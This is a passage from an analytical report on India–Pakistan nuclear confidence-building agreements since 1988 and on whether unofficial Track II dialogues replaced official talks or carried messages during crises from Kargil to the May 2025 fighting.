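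If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only actions "aimed at" damage, but he is not a neutral witness. Outsiders also do not know whether Pakistan lists anything at Kirana Hills. Pakistan could pursue the question only through ordinary diplomatic channels, and the contact clause it gave up in 1988 would have been useful.

The two agreements of 6 April 1991 dealt with conventional forces. In the winter of 1986–87, Brasstacks, a huge Indian exercise near the border, had led Pakistan to move troops forward. The first agreement requires the two countries' forces to avoid major exercises close to each other. If one side holds an exercise within certain distances, it must not point its main force at the other country. Each side must give between 15 and 90 days' notice of major exercises. The second agreement keeps combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the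 other country's airspace, although unarmed transport aircraft may fly closer.

The 1991 agreements do not limit how many troops either country may station near the border, and the negotiators did not have armed drones in mind. The agreements also provide for no inspections, but both governments have a fair chance of noticing a breach, because a division on the move is hard to hide and each side can follow the other's aircraft on radar.

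India still invokes the agreement on exercises, under which Indian and Pakistani warships are supposed to stay three nautical miles apart in international waters. After a collision in the north Arabian Sea in September 2026, India protested that a Pakistani warship had breached Article 10 of the agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). This is only India's account of the collision, but the protest suggests that India still considers the agreement to be in force.

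### From chemical weapons to nuclear accidents

In August 1992 the two governments declared that they would never develop, produce, acquire or use chemical weapons. The declaration is unusual among the ten measures because it rules out a whole class of weapon. It had no provision for inspection, and India signed it while holding an undisclosed stockpile of roughly a thousand tonnes of chemical weapons. India revealed the stockpile only in 1997, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global treaty that bans such weapons, and finished destroying it in 2009 under international inspection. Pakistan also joined the convention and declared no stockpile.

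The next document came after the nuclear tests of 1998 and less than three months before the fighting at Kargil began. The two foreign secretaries signed it on 21 February 1999, when India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, visited Lahore. The memorandum was mostly a list of things to negotiate. The governments agreed to discuss their nuclear doctrines, notify each other of ballistic missile tests, report nuclear accidents, improve their hotlines and conclude an agreement on incidents at sea. They also stated that each would keep to its own moratorium on nuclear tests unless "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests.

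Two items on the list in the Lahore memorandum became agreements years later, and both texts refer to the memorandum in their opening lines. The governments never concluded the agreement on incidents at sea, so when the warships collided in 2026, India had to rely on an article in the 1991 agreement on army, navy and air force exercises.

The first of the two, *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2005), covers missile tests. Each country must give the other at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. It must launch the missile at least 40 kilometres from the international boundary and the Line of Control, aim for an impact area at least 75 kilometres from them, and keep the missile's path from crossing either line. The copy in Stimson Center's *Agreement Between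 India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012) gives 70 kilometres for the impact area, but the signed text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, is the better authority.

The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, its main omission, or air defence missiles. India tested two air defence missiles on the day of the signing, Dawn reported. Compliance has been patchy even for the missiles the agreement does cover. The Stimson paper reports that India tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile in 2016 without telling Pakistan, and that both countries have sometimes failed to give notice of short-range tests. The agreement also calls for yearly consultations on how it is working, but the last official nuclear talks took place in December 2012. It renews automatically every five years unless one side decides otherwise, and neither is known to have withdrawn.

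On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The Stimson paper argues that notice of cruise missile tests would have helped Pakistan prepare for such an event. That seems doubtful, because nobody can give notice of an accident. The paper is more persuasive in criticizing India for not using the hotline between the two countries' foreign secretaries that day, since the hotline exists to clear up such misunderstandings.

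Most accounts date that hotline to 2004, when the governments agreed to create it, but the governments were still planning to set it up in August 2005, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). As far as is publicly known, neither foreign secretary has used it in a crisis. The governments signed the coast guard agreement on the same day as the missile agreement. It set up a link between India's coast guard and Pakistan's Maritime Security Agency.

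The newest agreement, signed in 2007, covers accidents with nuclear weapons. India's Ministry of External Affairs has published this text too. Tariq Osman Hyder, who later took part in the Ottawa Dialogue, signed it for Pakistan. Each government must immediately inform the other of an accident that could spread radioactive fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war, and must act in a way that reduces the chance of being misread. Each must also maintain its safeguards against accidents, but only "as it deems necessary". The agreement does not cover accidents at civilian reactors, and neither side can inspect the other's precautions. No accident covered by the agreement is known to have happened, so it remains untested.

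This agreement may no longer be in force. Unlike the missile agreement, it expires after five years unless both governments agree to extend it. They extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, when Pakistan proposed the extension and India accepted in a diplomatic note, as Dawn reported. The 2017 extension ran until 2022, according to *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither government is known to have announced another extension or said that the agreement had lapsed. The Stimson paper still counted it among four existing nuclear measures in 2024. The governments may have renewed it without an announcement, although they made the earlier extensions public.

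### After April 2025

The attack near Pahalgam on 22 April 2025 led both governments to suspend other parts of the relationship. India put the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers, "in abeyance". It also closed the main land crossing, cancelled visas and expelled Pakistan's military attachés. Pakistan stopped trade with India, closed its airspace to Indian airlines and expelled India's attachés.

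Pakistan also reserved the right to suspend every bilateral agreement with India, including the 1972 Simla Agreement, in which the two countries agreed to settle their disputes peacefully and respect the Line of Control. Taken literally, this threat covered all the measures in the table. But Pakistan handed over its nuclear list on time the following January. The two governments also exchanged lists that day of the prisoners each held from the other country, under a separate 2008 agreement, as Telegraph India's *India and Pakistan continue over 30-year practice of nuclear facility list exchange* reports.

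The attack and the war that followed did more damage to trade, travel and water-sharing than to the nuclear measures. The most likely reason is that a list of coordinates is easy to provide. Neither government gains much by withholding it, and doing so would make the other fear for the safety of its nuclear sites.

### What each side offered and the other refused

The US government had hoped that the 1988 agreement would lead to real limits. Mehmood quotes a 1986 memorandum from Ronald Reagan's National Security Council proposing that the two countries add "a deal on non-manufacture, non-testing and non-transfer of nuclear weapons". Indian and Pakistani leaders did discuss nonproliferation when they met in December 1988. By late 1989, elections in India and the uprising in Kashmir had ended the attempt. Iqbal Akhund, then Pakistan's national security adviser, later wrote that "in the end,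 it came to nothing".

Before the 1998 tests, most proposals came from Pakistan. It offered mutual inspections and suggested that the two countries join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. In 1991 it called for a conference with India, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. Under that plan, India and Pakistan would have forgone nuclear weapons, with verification, and the three larger powers would have promised not to use theirs against South Asia and to help any victim of an attack. India rejected the plan outright. It maintained that disarmament had to be global, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminated by allowing the five established nuclear powers to keep their weapons.

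India also declined to make a bilateral commitment on nuclear tests. Pakistan proposed a bilateral test ban in 1987, and in 2016 it offered to turn the two countries' separate moratoria into a binding arrangement. India preferred its own voluntary moratorium and did not want to treat testing as a matter between itself and Pakistan. A bilateral ban would have made little practical difference as long as neither country wanted to test, but it would have made India's restraint an obligation to Pakistan, which a future Indian test would have violated.

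Pakistan made its broadest offer in October 1998, five months after the tests. Its "strategic restraint regime" linked restraint on nuclear weapons and missiles to a balance in conventional forces and a settlement of disputes, above all Kashmir. The nuclear part alone would have been arms control, since it included keeping ballistic missiles undeployed, but Pakistan was not offering it separately. India refused to link nuclear restraint to the size of its army or to Kashmir, and it argued that its forces also had to deal with China.

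India's main offer, made in 1994 and again in 1998, was an agreement that neither country would be the first to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan refused because it relies on the threat of first use to deter an attack by India's larger conventional forces. The agreement would not have removed any warheads, and Pakistan could not have verified India's side of it, since there is nothing to inspect in a promise about a future war. Pakistan would still have had to give up more than India, which had adopted a no-first-use policy without an agreement.

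India also wanted to extend the 1988 agreement to cities and economic targets. NTI reports that Pakistan repeatedly refused. Mehmood thinks the extension would have upset the balance between reassurance and deterrence that makes the original agreement acceptable to both countries, because a government that promises to spare cities gives up much of its nuclear threat. NTI makes a similar point about India, whose own draft doctrine depended on threatening unacceptable damage.

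Some of the rejected proposals did not concern weapons. In 2012 Pakistan proposed that the two countries exchange information on nuclear safety and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and give each other early warning of nuclear emergencies. These were among the easiest proposals either side had made, but India rejected them on the grounds that international conventions already provided for this. The Stimson paper points out that the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents encourages its members to make additional bilateral arrangements, which weakens India's objection.

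### How accurate is "no arms control agreements"?

Specialists disagree more about what to call arms control than about what the two governments signed. Mehmood calls the 1988 agreement the oldest nuclear arms control agreement between the two countries, because he counts rules about how governments behave with their weapons as a form of arms control. The Stimson paper treats the same agreement as a confidence-building measure and concludes that such measures have not led to any substantive nuclear arms control.

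The phrase "without arms control agreements" is slightly wrong, even if arms control means only limits on the weapons themselves. The 1992 declaration prohibited chemical weapons, although India destroyed its stockpile only under a global treaty with inspectors. The 2005 agreement limits testing a little by barring both countries from firing ballistic missiles from sites right beside the border. The 1991 agreements restrict where forces may exercise and fly, which comes close to a limit on deployment. The Lahore memorandum mentions nuclear testing, but it only records the moratorium that each government had declared and could end on its own.

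India and Pakistan have never agreed to limit the number, type or deployment of their nuclear weapons or missiles. Nothing they signed prevented India from deploying nuclear warheads, and SIPRI now thinks India may have deployed 12, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). Agreements have also become less frequent. The governments agreed on the first four measures in less than two and a half years, before Neemrana existed, and on the other six over the next sixteen years. In the nineteen years since, they have added no new nuclear measure and may have let one expire.

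## Did unofficial talks take the place of official ones?

On the displacement view, unofficial talks made official ones less likely or less serious, because they gave both governments an easy way to look engaged.

### How displacement would work

A government that refuses to talk to a nuclear-armed neighbour faces complaints from foreign governments and from people at home who fear a war. These complaints are easier to answer if retired ambassadors are still meeting in Bangkok, because ministers can say, without conceding anything, that contact continues. In 1997, after a three-year lapse in official talks, Shah concluded that both governments had found it valuable to have Neemrana available. He counted this in Neemrana's favour, but a government that is content with an unofficial channel has less reason to reopen the official one.

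Tariq Rashid Khan, a retired Pakistani major general, defended such meetings in Al Jazeera's *Are India and Pakistan quietly preparing to restart dialogue?* He said they were no substitute for official diplomacy and called them "a safety valve". If they did relieve pressure, some of that pressure might otherwise have pushed the governments to negotiate.

Foreign sponsors could unintentionally add to the problem. A foundation or a foreign ministry can pay for a meeting and report on who came, but it cannot deliver a treaty. According to a commentary on the website New Age Islam, foreign governments spent generously on India–Pakistan conversations for a couple of decades, and funders came to prefer groups that included former diplomats, generals or politicians. Sponsors who are satisfied with well-attended meetings may press the two governments less. Shah noticed that Pakistan's foreign ministry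 tacitly endorsed dialogues that had a third party's approval and dismissed those that Indians and Pakistanis organised themselves, which makes sense if the ministry was partly trying to please foreign governments.

The participants also have an interest in continuing the talks. *Tracks of diplomacy*, a 2014 column in the Deccan Chronicle, teased the academics and retired officials who "tend to make a full-time vocation of such parleying", but said it might be unfair to condemn the whole practice.

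Governments could also leave the hardest subjects to unofficial participants, who cannot make commitments on their behalf. For example, neither foreign ministry had to take a position on the Ottawa group's 2011 proposal to retire particular missiles. But participants do not always use their freedom to depart from official positions. Radha Kumar, an Indian academic who once took part in such meetings, told ETV Bharat's *India, Pakistan Keep Holding Track II Meetings Yet Formal Ties Remain Icy* (2026) that much India–Pakistan Track II "ends up being mouthpieces of governments". *Diplomacy on the Brink*, an article in the Pakistani magazine Newsline, reported that this habit sometimes frustrated those involved and gave them less reason to continue. If so, each government hears the other's familiar position at no risk to itself, and the talks make no progress on the subject.

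### Few critics make the argument outright

Unofficial dialogue has many critics in both countries, but hardly any claim that it displaced official talks. Radha Kumar called the lack of frankness one of Track II's "small constraints", but she still thought such groups could prepare the ground for governments.

B. Raman, a retired official of India's Cabinet Secretariat, criticized the seminars much more harshly in 2003. In Outlook India's *The Tracks To Nowhere*, he wrote that they had produced bonhomie but no substantive results, and that repeated attempts at unconventional diplomacy would be counterproductive. He reasoned that Pakistan's army took conciliatory approaches as a sign that India's will was weakening. He wanted India to keep ordinary lines of communication open and either retaliate covertly for terrorism or wait for a more reasonable leadership in Islamabad, rather than replace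 the seminars with official negotiations.

Some Indian critics today object to any talks with Pakistan. Raksha Anirveda's *Track dialogue India should avoid talks with Pakistan* (2026) accepts that quiet contacts with China have helped restore confidence along that border but doubts that similar contacts would work with Pakistan. People who hold this view fear that unofficial talks will lead to official ones, rather than replace them.

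Bhadrakumar, a retired Indian diplomat, repeats Montville's rule that Track II cannot replace talks between governments, and Kashmir Times' *India–Pakistan Track II must also include Afghanistan and China* calls it insufficient on its own. Neither argues that the meetings have kept governments from negotiating. Havewala, writing for the Stimson Center shortly before the foreign ministers met in July 2010, argued that Track II would not undermine political dialogue. She reasoned that agreements between governments may fail if the two publics remain hostile, and that wider contact could reduce the hostility.

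The claim that unofficial talks took the place of official ones is mostly an inference from how governments and donors might behave. It could still be true without direct testimony, because participants have little reason to say that their own work does harm, and officials who used the meetings as cover would be unlikely to admit it.

### Neemrana's return in April 2018

The revival of the Neemrana dialogue is the best example for the view that unofficial talks took the place of official ones. The dialogue met in Islamabad from 28 to 30 April 2018, its first session in three years, while India was refusing structured talks with Pakistan. The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, reported that Pakistan was understood to have taken the initiative. Former cabinet secretary Surendra Singh led nine Indians, and former foreign secretary Inam ul Haq led ten Pakistanis.

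A few days later, reporters asked India's foreign ministry spokesman, Raveesh Kumar, whether India had softened its position. He said it had not, and that "terror and talks cannot go together". He also said that exchanges such as Neemrana were a normal part of relations between the two civil societies, and mentioned the regular contact between the two armies' directors general of military operations. Asked whether the government had approved the meeting, he did not say, replying that "the only thing you need for such dialogues is a valid visa".

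In the same briefing, the ministry refused to negotiate and said that contact was continuing. Officials also had more to do with the meeting than the remark about visas implied. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that visas had become almost impossible to get, but Pakistan let the Indians in for Neemrana, and both its foreign secretary and India's high commissioner in Islamabad hosted the delegates. The News also complained that India's foreign ministry had leaked word of the meeting to selected journalists while the Pakistanis kept quiet. If that is true, New Delhi may have wanted some credit for staying in touch.

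The example is weaker than it looks. India had shelved its plans for official talks after the Pathankot attack of January 2016, when Neemrana was dormant, so Neemrana cannot have caused the refusal. It could have prolonged the refusal only if India would otherwise have felt pressed to negotiate, and Raveesh Kumar's answers contain no sign of such pressure. He also played the meeting down, whereas a government using it as evidence of engagement would probably have emphasized it.

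Pakistan's government had its own reasons for caution, as it was preparing for an election and, The News reported, did not want opponents to call it "Modi ka yar", or Modi's friend. That September, India accepted an invitation from Pakistan's new prime minister, Imran Khan, for the foreign ministers to meet in New York. India withdrew a day later, citing the killing of security personnel in Kashmir and Pakistani postage stamps that it said glorified terrorism. Neemrana's revival had not stopped India from agreeing to the meeting, and India did not mention the revival when it withdrew.

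The April 2018 agenda also fits poorly with the view that unofficial talks displaced official ones. According to The Statesman, the Neemrana delegates concentrated on culture, trade and contact between ordinary people. When terrorism came up, the Indians explained why their government would not hold talks and the Pakistanis described what their country had done against militants. The governments had not handed their nuclear disputes to the Neemrana delegates. No officials were dealing with those disputes at the time and, as far as the reports show, the delegates were not either.

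### What stopped first

One briefing can't settle the matter, but the dates of official and unofficial talks since 1990 offer a broader test. Three accounts of how the two are related lead to different expectations:

- **Displacement:** unofficial activity grows first, and official talks shrink afterwards.
- **Gap-filling:** official talks stop first, and unofficial activity grows afterwards.
- **Dependence:** official and unofficial talks fade together, because the unofficial ones need a working official relationship.

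| Period | Official talks | What stopped or restarted them | Unofficial activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to January 1994 | Seven rounds between foreign secretaries | Deadlock over Kashmir stopped them | USIS discussions from 1990; Neemrana from October 1991 |
| 1994 to March 1997 | None between foreign secretaries | They restarted after Nawaz Sharif won Pakistan's election | Rapid growth; more than forty initiatives across South Asia by 1997 |
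| March 1997 to May 1999 | Foreign secretaries agree on eight subjects; Lahore summit | The fighting at Kargil stopped them | Neemrana, the Shanghai Process and the summer school all active |
| 1999 to 2003 | Agra summit of July 2001, without agreement | The attack on India's parliament in December 2001 ended most contact; Vajpayee offered talks in April 2003 | Seminars until the attack, fewer afterwards; Stimson workshops in 2002 and 2003 |
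| 2004 to November 2008 | Composite Dialogue | The Mumbai attacks stopped it | Busy, with new dialogues on Kashmir from 2005 |
| November 2008 to February 2011 | Occasional meetings of ministers and officials | The prime ministers agreed in April 2010 to resume | Ottawa nuclear group from April 2009 |
| 2011 to January 2013 | Two rounds on most of the earlier subjects | Killings of soldiers on the Line of Control stopped them | Ottawa group publishes its longest list |
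| 2013 to January 2016 | Two planned meetings collapse; a new programme agreed in December 2015 | The Pathankot attack stopped the programme before it began | Ottawa and Chaophraya continue; Neemrana lapses around 2015 |
| 2016 to July 2019 | None; foreign ministers' meeting called off in 2018 | Attacks at Uri and Pulwama | Neemrana returns in April 2018 |
| August 2019 to April 2025 | None; renewed ceasefire in February 2021 | India changed Kashmir's status and Pakistan downgraded relations | Fewer dialogues, less foreign money |
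| Since April 2025 | Almost none | The Pahalgam attack and the fighting in May | About a dozen dialogues active in April 2026 |

(Accounts differ on when the Composite Dialogue began. The governments agreed on its subjects in 1997, but Havewala, like most writers, counts from 2004, when they started to work through all eight of them regularly.)

Only the first row shows unofficial talks starting before official ones stopped, as displacement would require. Neemrana began in 1991, but the foreign secretaries kept meeting for more than two years afterwards and stopped in 1994 because they could not agree on Kashmir. Relations then worsened for reasons unrelated to the unofficial talks. Raman recalls that in 1994 Benazir Bhutto's government closed India's consulate in Karachi because it suspected Indian intelligence officers there of organising violence in the city. By 2003 the governments had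 also stopped meetings between their home secretaries on border security and between the heads of their drug control agencies. The unofficial talks could not have replaced those meetings, because they brought together retired ambassadors to discuss nuclear doctrine.

Most of the later breaks in official talks followed a war or an attack, but others followed disputes over who could discuss Kashmir and with whom. In August 2014 India cancelled talks between the foreign secretaries because Pakistan's high commissioner had met Kashmiri separatists. The next year Modi and Sharif agreed at Ufa, in Russia, that their national security advisers would meet in New Delhi. South Asian Voices' *Dialogue of the Deaf and Blind* describes how that meeting collapsed. Pakistan took the phrase "all outstanding issues" in the Ufa statement to include Kashmir, and insisted on meeting the separatists first. The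 article puts more of the blame on Pakistan, though others would blame India. Neither government cited the existence of Track II as a reason for staying away.

The 1990s better fit the view that unofficial talks filled gaps left by official ones. The foreign secretaries did not meet for three years, during which the Shanghai Process began and the People's Forum held its first conventions. Shah wrote that Neemrana had served to fill "the dialogue gap". Once the governments resumed talks in 1997, he suggested that Track II should widen its subjects, because military questions were back on the official agenda. The Ottawa group's first meeting, five months after the Mumbai attacks, fits the same pattern. But the governments resumed regular talks in 2011, when the group was most active, which would have been unlikely if unofficial talks had been satisfying the demand for official ones.

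Official and unofficial talks grew together from 2004 to 2008. In *Reviving The Indo-Pakistan Peace Process* (The Friday Times, 2026), the Pakistani scholar Moonis Ahmar writes that both were central to the peace process before relations worsened. He wants the two governments to revive all the tracks together, and he doesn't regard the unofficial ones as competitors to the official ones.

### Why the unofficial talks faded too

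Since about 2015, unofficial talks have seemed to depend on official ones more than replace them. For *India-Pakistan crisis deepened by lack of informal diplomacy*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Singh (2025) interviewed people who had run dialogues in better years, including Sushobha Barve, head of the Centre for Dialogue and Reconciliation in New Delhi. Her centre held civil society dialogues on Kashmir between 2005 and 2015, and she recalled that India's prime minister had received its members several times. In 2025 she told Singh, "When governments aren't engaged in any formal dialogue, track II loses its relevance", and said that it loses its funding too.

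Barve depends on that funding, so she has a reason to complain about losing it, but Singh found a donor whose behaviour supports her account. The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, had organised trust-building dialogues between Indians and Pakistanis. Its India director, Christoph Mohr, told Singh that in 2025 it was no longer working on Pakistan or on any regional peace mechanism. It had moved on to India's relations with Germany and the European Union. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that meetings alone satisfy donors, since the foundation could have kept paying for them.

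Foreign governments have not treated unofficial talks as enough. The United States, Britain and Gulf governments pressed India and Pakistan to stop fighting in May 2025, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). The report recommends that friendly governments keep urging the two countries to settle their differences. It also recommends a new high-level back channel, although unofficial meetings had already resumed by the time it was published.

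The number of dialogues has fallen, by the best count available. Hindustan Times' *India, Pakistan held Track 1.5, 2 meetings after Op Sindoor*, from April 2026, cites people familiar with the meetings who said there had once been about 20 separate Track II contacts, without saying when, and that about a dozen were still active. Shah's figure of more than forty for 1997 can't be compared with these because it covers initiatives across South Asia, many of them broader than India and Pakistan. A count may also miss part of the decline because it doesn't show who attended. India used to send the official who heads its Pakistan desk to some rounds of an annual security conference in the Gulf, but it sent no serving official to a similar meeting in London in July 2025.

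The unofficial talks that remain seem to be less candid and less productive. ICPS's *The Deep Freeze* describes the meetings after Pahalgam as self-censored. Maleeha Lodhi, a former Pakistani ambassador, writes in Dawn's *A year on, stalemate persists* that in a year of meetings, former officials only restated known positions. The Pakistanis suggested a back channel, without success, and the Indians told them that Modi's government was averse to any dialogue, formal or informal. This suggests that the Indian government did not want unofficial talks to take the place of official ones.

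Still, the same events may have damaged both official and unofficial talks, so the decline of unofficial talks does not prove that they needed official ones. The Mumbai attacks discredited peace efforts in general, according to Kashmir Times' *Vanishing Indo-Pak Bridges*, and after 2014 Modi's government rebuffed civil society groups that tried to get involved in diplomacy. Modi mocked such people as the "Khan Market Gang", after an expensive shopping district in Delhi. India also tightened its law on foreign contributions, in 2018 according to Singh, and many organisations lost the licences they needed to receive money from abroad. Those organisations would have struggled even if official talks had been frequent.

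Raman's account of the seminars after the attack on parliament also leaves the cause of their decline unclear. They became less frequent as official contact collapsed, but India and Pakistan had also suspended the buses, trains and flights between them, so retired generals could not easily travel. Kaye found that stalled official talks hindered unofficial ones in the Middle East as well, which makes it more plausible that unofficial talks generally depend on official ones. That finding does not show how much of the decline in South Asia came from the lack of official talks and how much from visas, money and public anger.

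It is also hard to tell from the timing whether unofficial contact prolonged freezes that something else had begun. This is the most defensible version of the displacement argument, because it is consistent with attacks and wars having stopped the official talks. It requires only that unofficial contact made it easier for governments to leave them stopped. The lengths of the freezes are some evidence against it, since freezes should have become shorter as the unofficial dialogues declined if those dialogues were prolonging them. The freeze that began in 1994 lasted just over three years, at a time when unofficial dialogues were multiplying, and the one after Mumbai lasted a little over two. The present one has lasted more than thirteen years, interrupted by the attempts of 2015, and the unofficial dialogues have been shrinking for much of that time.

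That comparison rests on only three cases, and Indian policy changed a good deal between them. Anil Trigunayat, a former Indian ambassador, told ETV Bharat in 2026 that India felt no need to talk to Pakistan at this stage and wanted credible action against militant groups first. A government with that view may refuse official talks for years, whatever retired officials are doing in Doha or Bangkok. Dates also don't show how seriously officials negotiated when they did meet, as they did on nuclear measures in 2011 and 2012. To show that unofficial talks displaced official work in those meetings, a historian would need records of officials putting off a subject because an unofficial group was handling it, and no such record has become public.

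## Did the dialogues keep contact alive in crises?

Most defenders of the dialogues claim only that when serving officials stop speaking, retired ones can still meet and give each side some idea of the other's mood. One person familiar with the meetings held since May 2025 told Hindustan Times that they help "keep a channel of communication open" and "gauge the temperature between the two sides". General Manoj Naravane, the former Indian army chief who went to Colombo in June 2026, has said that contact between the two peoples matters "whether through Track 2 diplomacy or through sporting events". Robert Gates had the same idea when he proposed an unofficial dialogue in 1990.

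This argument often runs together three claims:

- unofficial meetings went on when official ones had stopped;
- what people said there reached those who were making the decisions; and
- the decision-makers acted differently as a result.

An attendance list is enough to show that a meeting took place. Showing that a message got through requires an account from someone who sent or received it, usually in a memoir or to a reporter. Showing that the message changed a leader's mind is harder still, because a leader who fears nuclear war has plenty of other reasons to stop escalating.

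India and Pakistan have been through five serious crises since their nuclear tests of 1998.

| Crisis | Channels reported to have carried messages | Unofficial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Prime ministers' telephone calls, a foreign minister's visit, private envoys, the army hotline, the US president | A Neemrana member served as an envoy; the Balusa Group met in Lahore that autumn |
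| Standoff of 2001–02 | American and British officials, the army hotline | Fewer seminars; a Stimson workshop on escalation |
| Mumbai, 2008 | The US secretary of state | A Balusa Group member was Pakistan's national security adviser; the Ottawa nuclear group first met five months later |
| Balakot, 2019 | Intelligence chiefs, India's national security adviser, Western ambassadors | A roundtable on Track II that October |
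| May 2025 | The army hotline, national security advisers, the United States and other governments | First known meeting two months later, in London |

### Kargil and the standoff of 2001–02

The two governments kept talking throughout the fighting at Kargil. Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif spoke by telephone, and Pakistan's foreign minister flew to New Delhi in June 1999. The fighting ended after Sharif went to Washington on 4 July and President Bill Clinton pressed him to withdraw. A week later the two armies' directors general of military operations met at the border to arrange the withdrawal.

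Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty (2024), in *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia*, quote Strobe Talbott, then US deputy secretary of state, who believed that Vajpayee and Sharif "did not realize how close they were to the brink". Indian officials have mostly rejected such talk as alarmist. If Talbott was right, both leaders lacked a warning they would believe, and retired officials who knew the other side might have given them one.

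That summer the prime ministers used private envoys alongside their diplomats, and a member of the Neemrana group, the retired foreign secretary Niaz Naik, carried messages for Sharif. But Naik could speak for Sharif only because Sharif had sent him, which made this a back channel rather than unofficial dialogue. It did not produce a settlement. Neemrana may have made Naik more familiar to the Indians, although they would have known a former foreign secretary anyway.

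Almost eight years of meetings had given India no warning of the operation. A few Pakistani generals planned it and kept it from most of their own colleagues, so retired officers had little chance of hearing about it. The Balusa Group met in Lahore that autumn, while other groups stopped meeting or took harder positions. By then Pakistan's troops had left the heights, so the meeting could help repair the relationship but could not affect the war.

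After the attack on India's parliament in December 2001, both armies stayed mobilised for about ten months, in what Cervasio and colleagues call the biggest military standoff between the two countries. India recalled its high commissioner and cut transport links, but the army hotline stayed open. American and British officials carried the most important messages. In June 2002 Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, got Pervez Musharraf to promise that militants would permanently stop crossing the Line of Control, and took that promise to New Delhi. Within days India reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. The public record shows who sent the message, what it said and how India responded, and no one has published evidence nearly as good for an unofficial meeting.

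Unofficial contact had shrunk by then. The Stimson Center's 2002 workshop addressed a subject related to events at the time, but most of the work it proposed to the two governments would have helped only in a later crisis.

### Mumbai and Balakot

During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, reached Mukherjee, who told her he had made no such threat. A retired diplomat with friends in New Delhi might also have been able to check the story, but Pakistan's air force would have been very unlikely to stand down on his word.

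Manmohan Singh came under pressure to attack the bases of Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the group behind the attacks. He decided against it because, according to Cervasio and colleagues, he thought restraint would do more to stop terrorism in the long run. That reasoning is enough to explain his decision, even if the dialogues had no influence on it.

Pakistan's national security adviser, Mahmud Ali Durrani, was a retired major general who had taken part in one of the dialogues, the Balusa Group. In January 2009 he publicly confirmed that the surviving gunman from the Mumbai attacks was Pakistani, as India had been saying for weeks. The prime minister dismissed him the same day for speaking without permission. Durrani may have learned from the Balusa meetings how much the admission would matter to Indians, or he may have thought denial was pointless.

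Much more is known about who spoke to whom during the 2019 crisis. On 14 February a bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammad, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft attacked the group's training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan.

Both sides did much of their signalling in public or through their choice of targets. Four days before the Indian strike, Pakistan's military spokesman said his country would respond to any attack. Narendra Modi reportedly insisted that the strike must not kill civilians or soldiers. When Pakistan retaliated the next day, its pilots had orders to release their weapons harmlessly near military targets.

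The crisis became more dangerous when Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot. Cervasio and colleagues cite press reports of two secret channels. In one, Anil Dhasmana, the head of India's foreign intelligence service, was in touch with Asim Munir, who then ran Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence and now commands the country's army. In the other, Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, reportedly told Munir that India's fight was with the militants but that India would escalate unless the pilot came home safely. India had nine missiles ready, according to Ajay Bisaria, then its high commissioner to Pakistan. Pakistani officials reportedly threatened to fire more in return.

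Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, freed the pilot two days after his capture and called the release a "gesture of peace". Bisaria credits India's missile threat instead, but part of his account is second-hand. A diplomat later told him what the American, British and French ambassadors had discussed with Pakistan's foreign secretary in Islamabad. Cervasio and colleagues say it is still unclear how the threat reached Pakistan. If that can stay unclear for five years, a private call between two retired generals could easily have escaped notice, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nobody made such calls.

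Naeem Salik, a former senior Pakistani officer, says the two countries had also misread each other before Balakot. In 2016 Indian troops raided across the Line of Control, and Pakistan denied that any attack had happened. According to Salik, Pakistan's leaders believed that India took the lack of a forceful response for weakness and therefore struck harder in 2019. Retired officers who met regularly should have been able to correct such a mistake. The dialogues continued in those years, though less often, but either nobody corrected it or the correction did not reach the people planning the strike. Salik may also be wrong about what India thought.

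People who run such dialogues have not claimed much for them in crises. Cervasio and colleagues wrote for BASIC, a London think tank that held three dialogues on nuclear risk in 2023 and 2024, one with Indian specialists, one with Pakistanis and one with both. The authors found that each side trusts the other to hold back in a crisis, and gave four reasons besides the fear of nuclear war:

- the closeness that comes from a shared history, culture and border, which they call "intimate enmity";
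- accounts of events that let both governments save face;
- confidence-building measures; and
- foreign governments that step in to control escalation.

In October 2019, Peter Jones, who convenes the Ottawa Dialogue, discussed the role of unofficial (Track II) dialogue during conflict with Pakistani specialists and retired officials. Jinnah Institute's *The Future of Dialogue and Escalation Dynamics in a Nuclear South Asia* (2019) reports that they concluded such dialogue helps create understanding, but that lasting progress depends on governments being willing to manage the conflict.

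### Who stopped the fighting in May 2025?

On 10 May 2025, after four days of drone, missile and artillery fire, India and Pakistan agreed to stop, but they disagree about how it happened. In India's account, as given in DNA India's *India-Pakistan Talks*, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and asked for an end to the air strikes. The two officers then agreed to stop firing on land, at sea and in the air. India says nobody mediated.

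Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and said the United States had mediated it. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he and Vice President JD Vance had spent two days speaking to leaders on both sides, including the prime ministers, Munir and the national security advisers. Pakistan thanked Trump and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. But Pakistan's military spokesman denied that his country had asked for a ceasefire and said India had made the first request.

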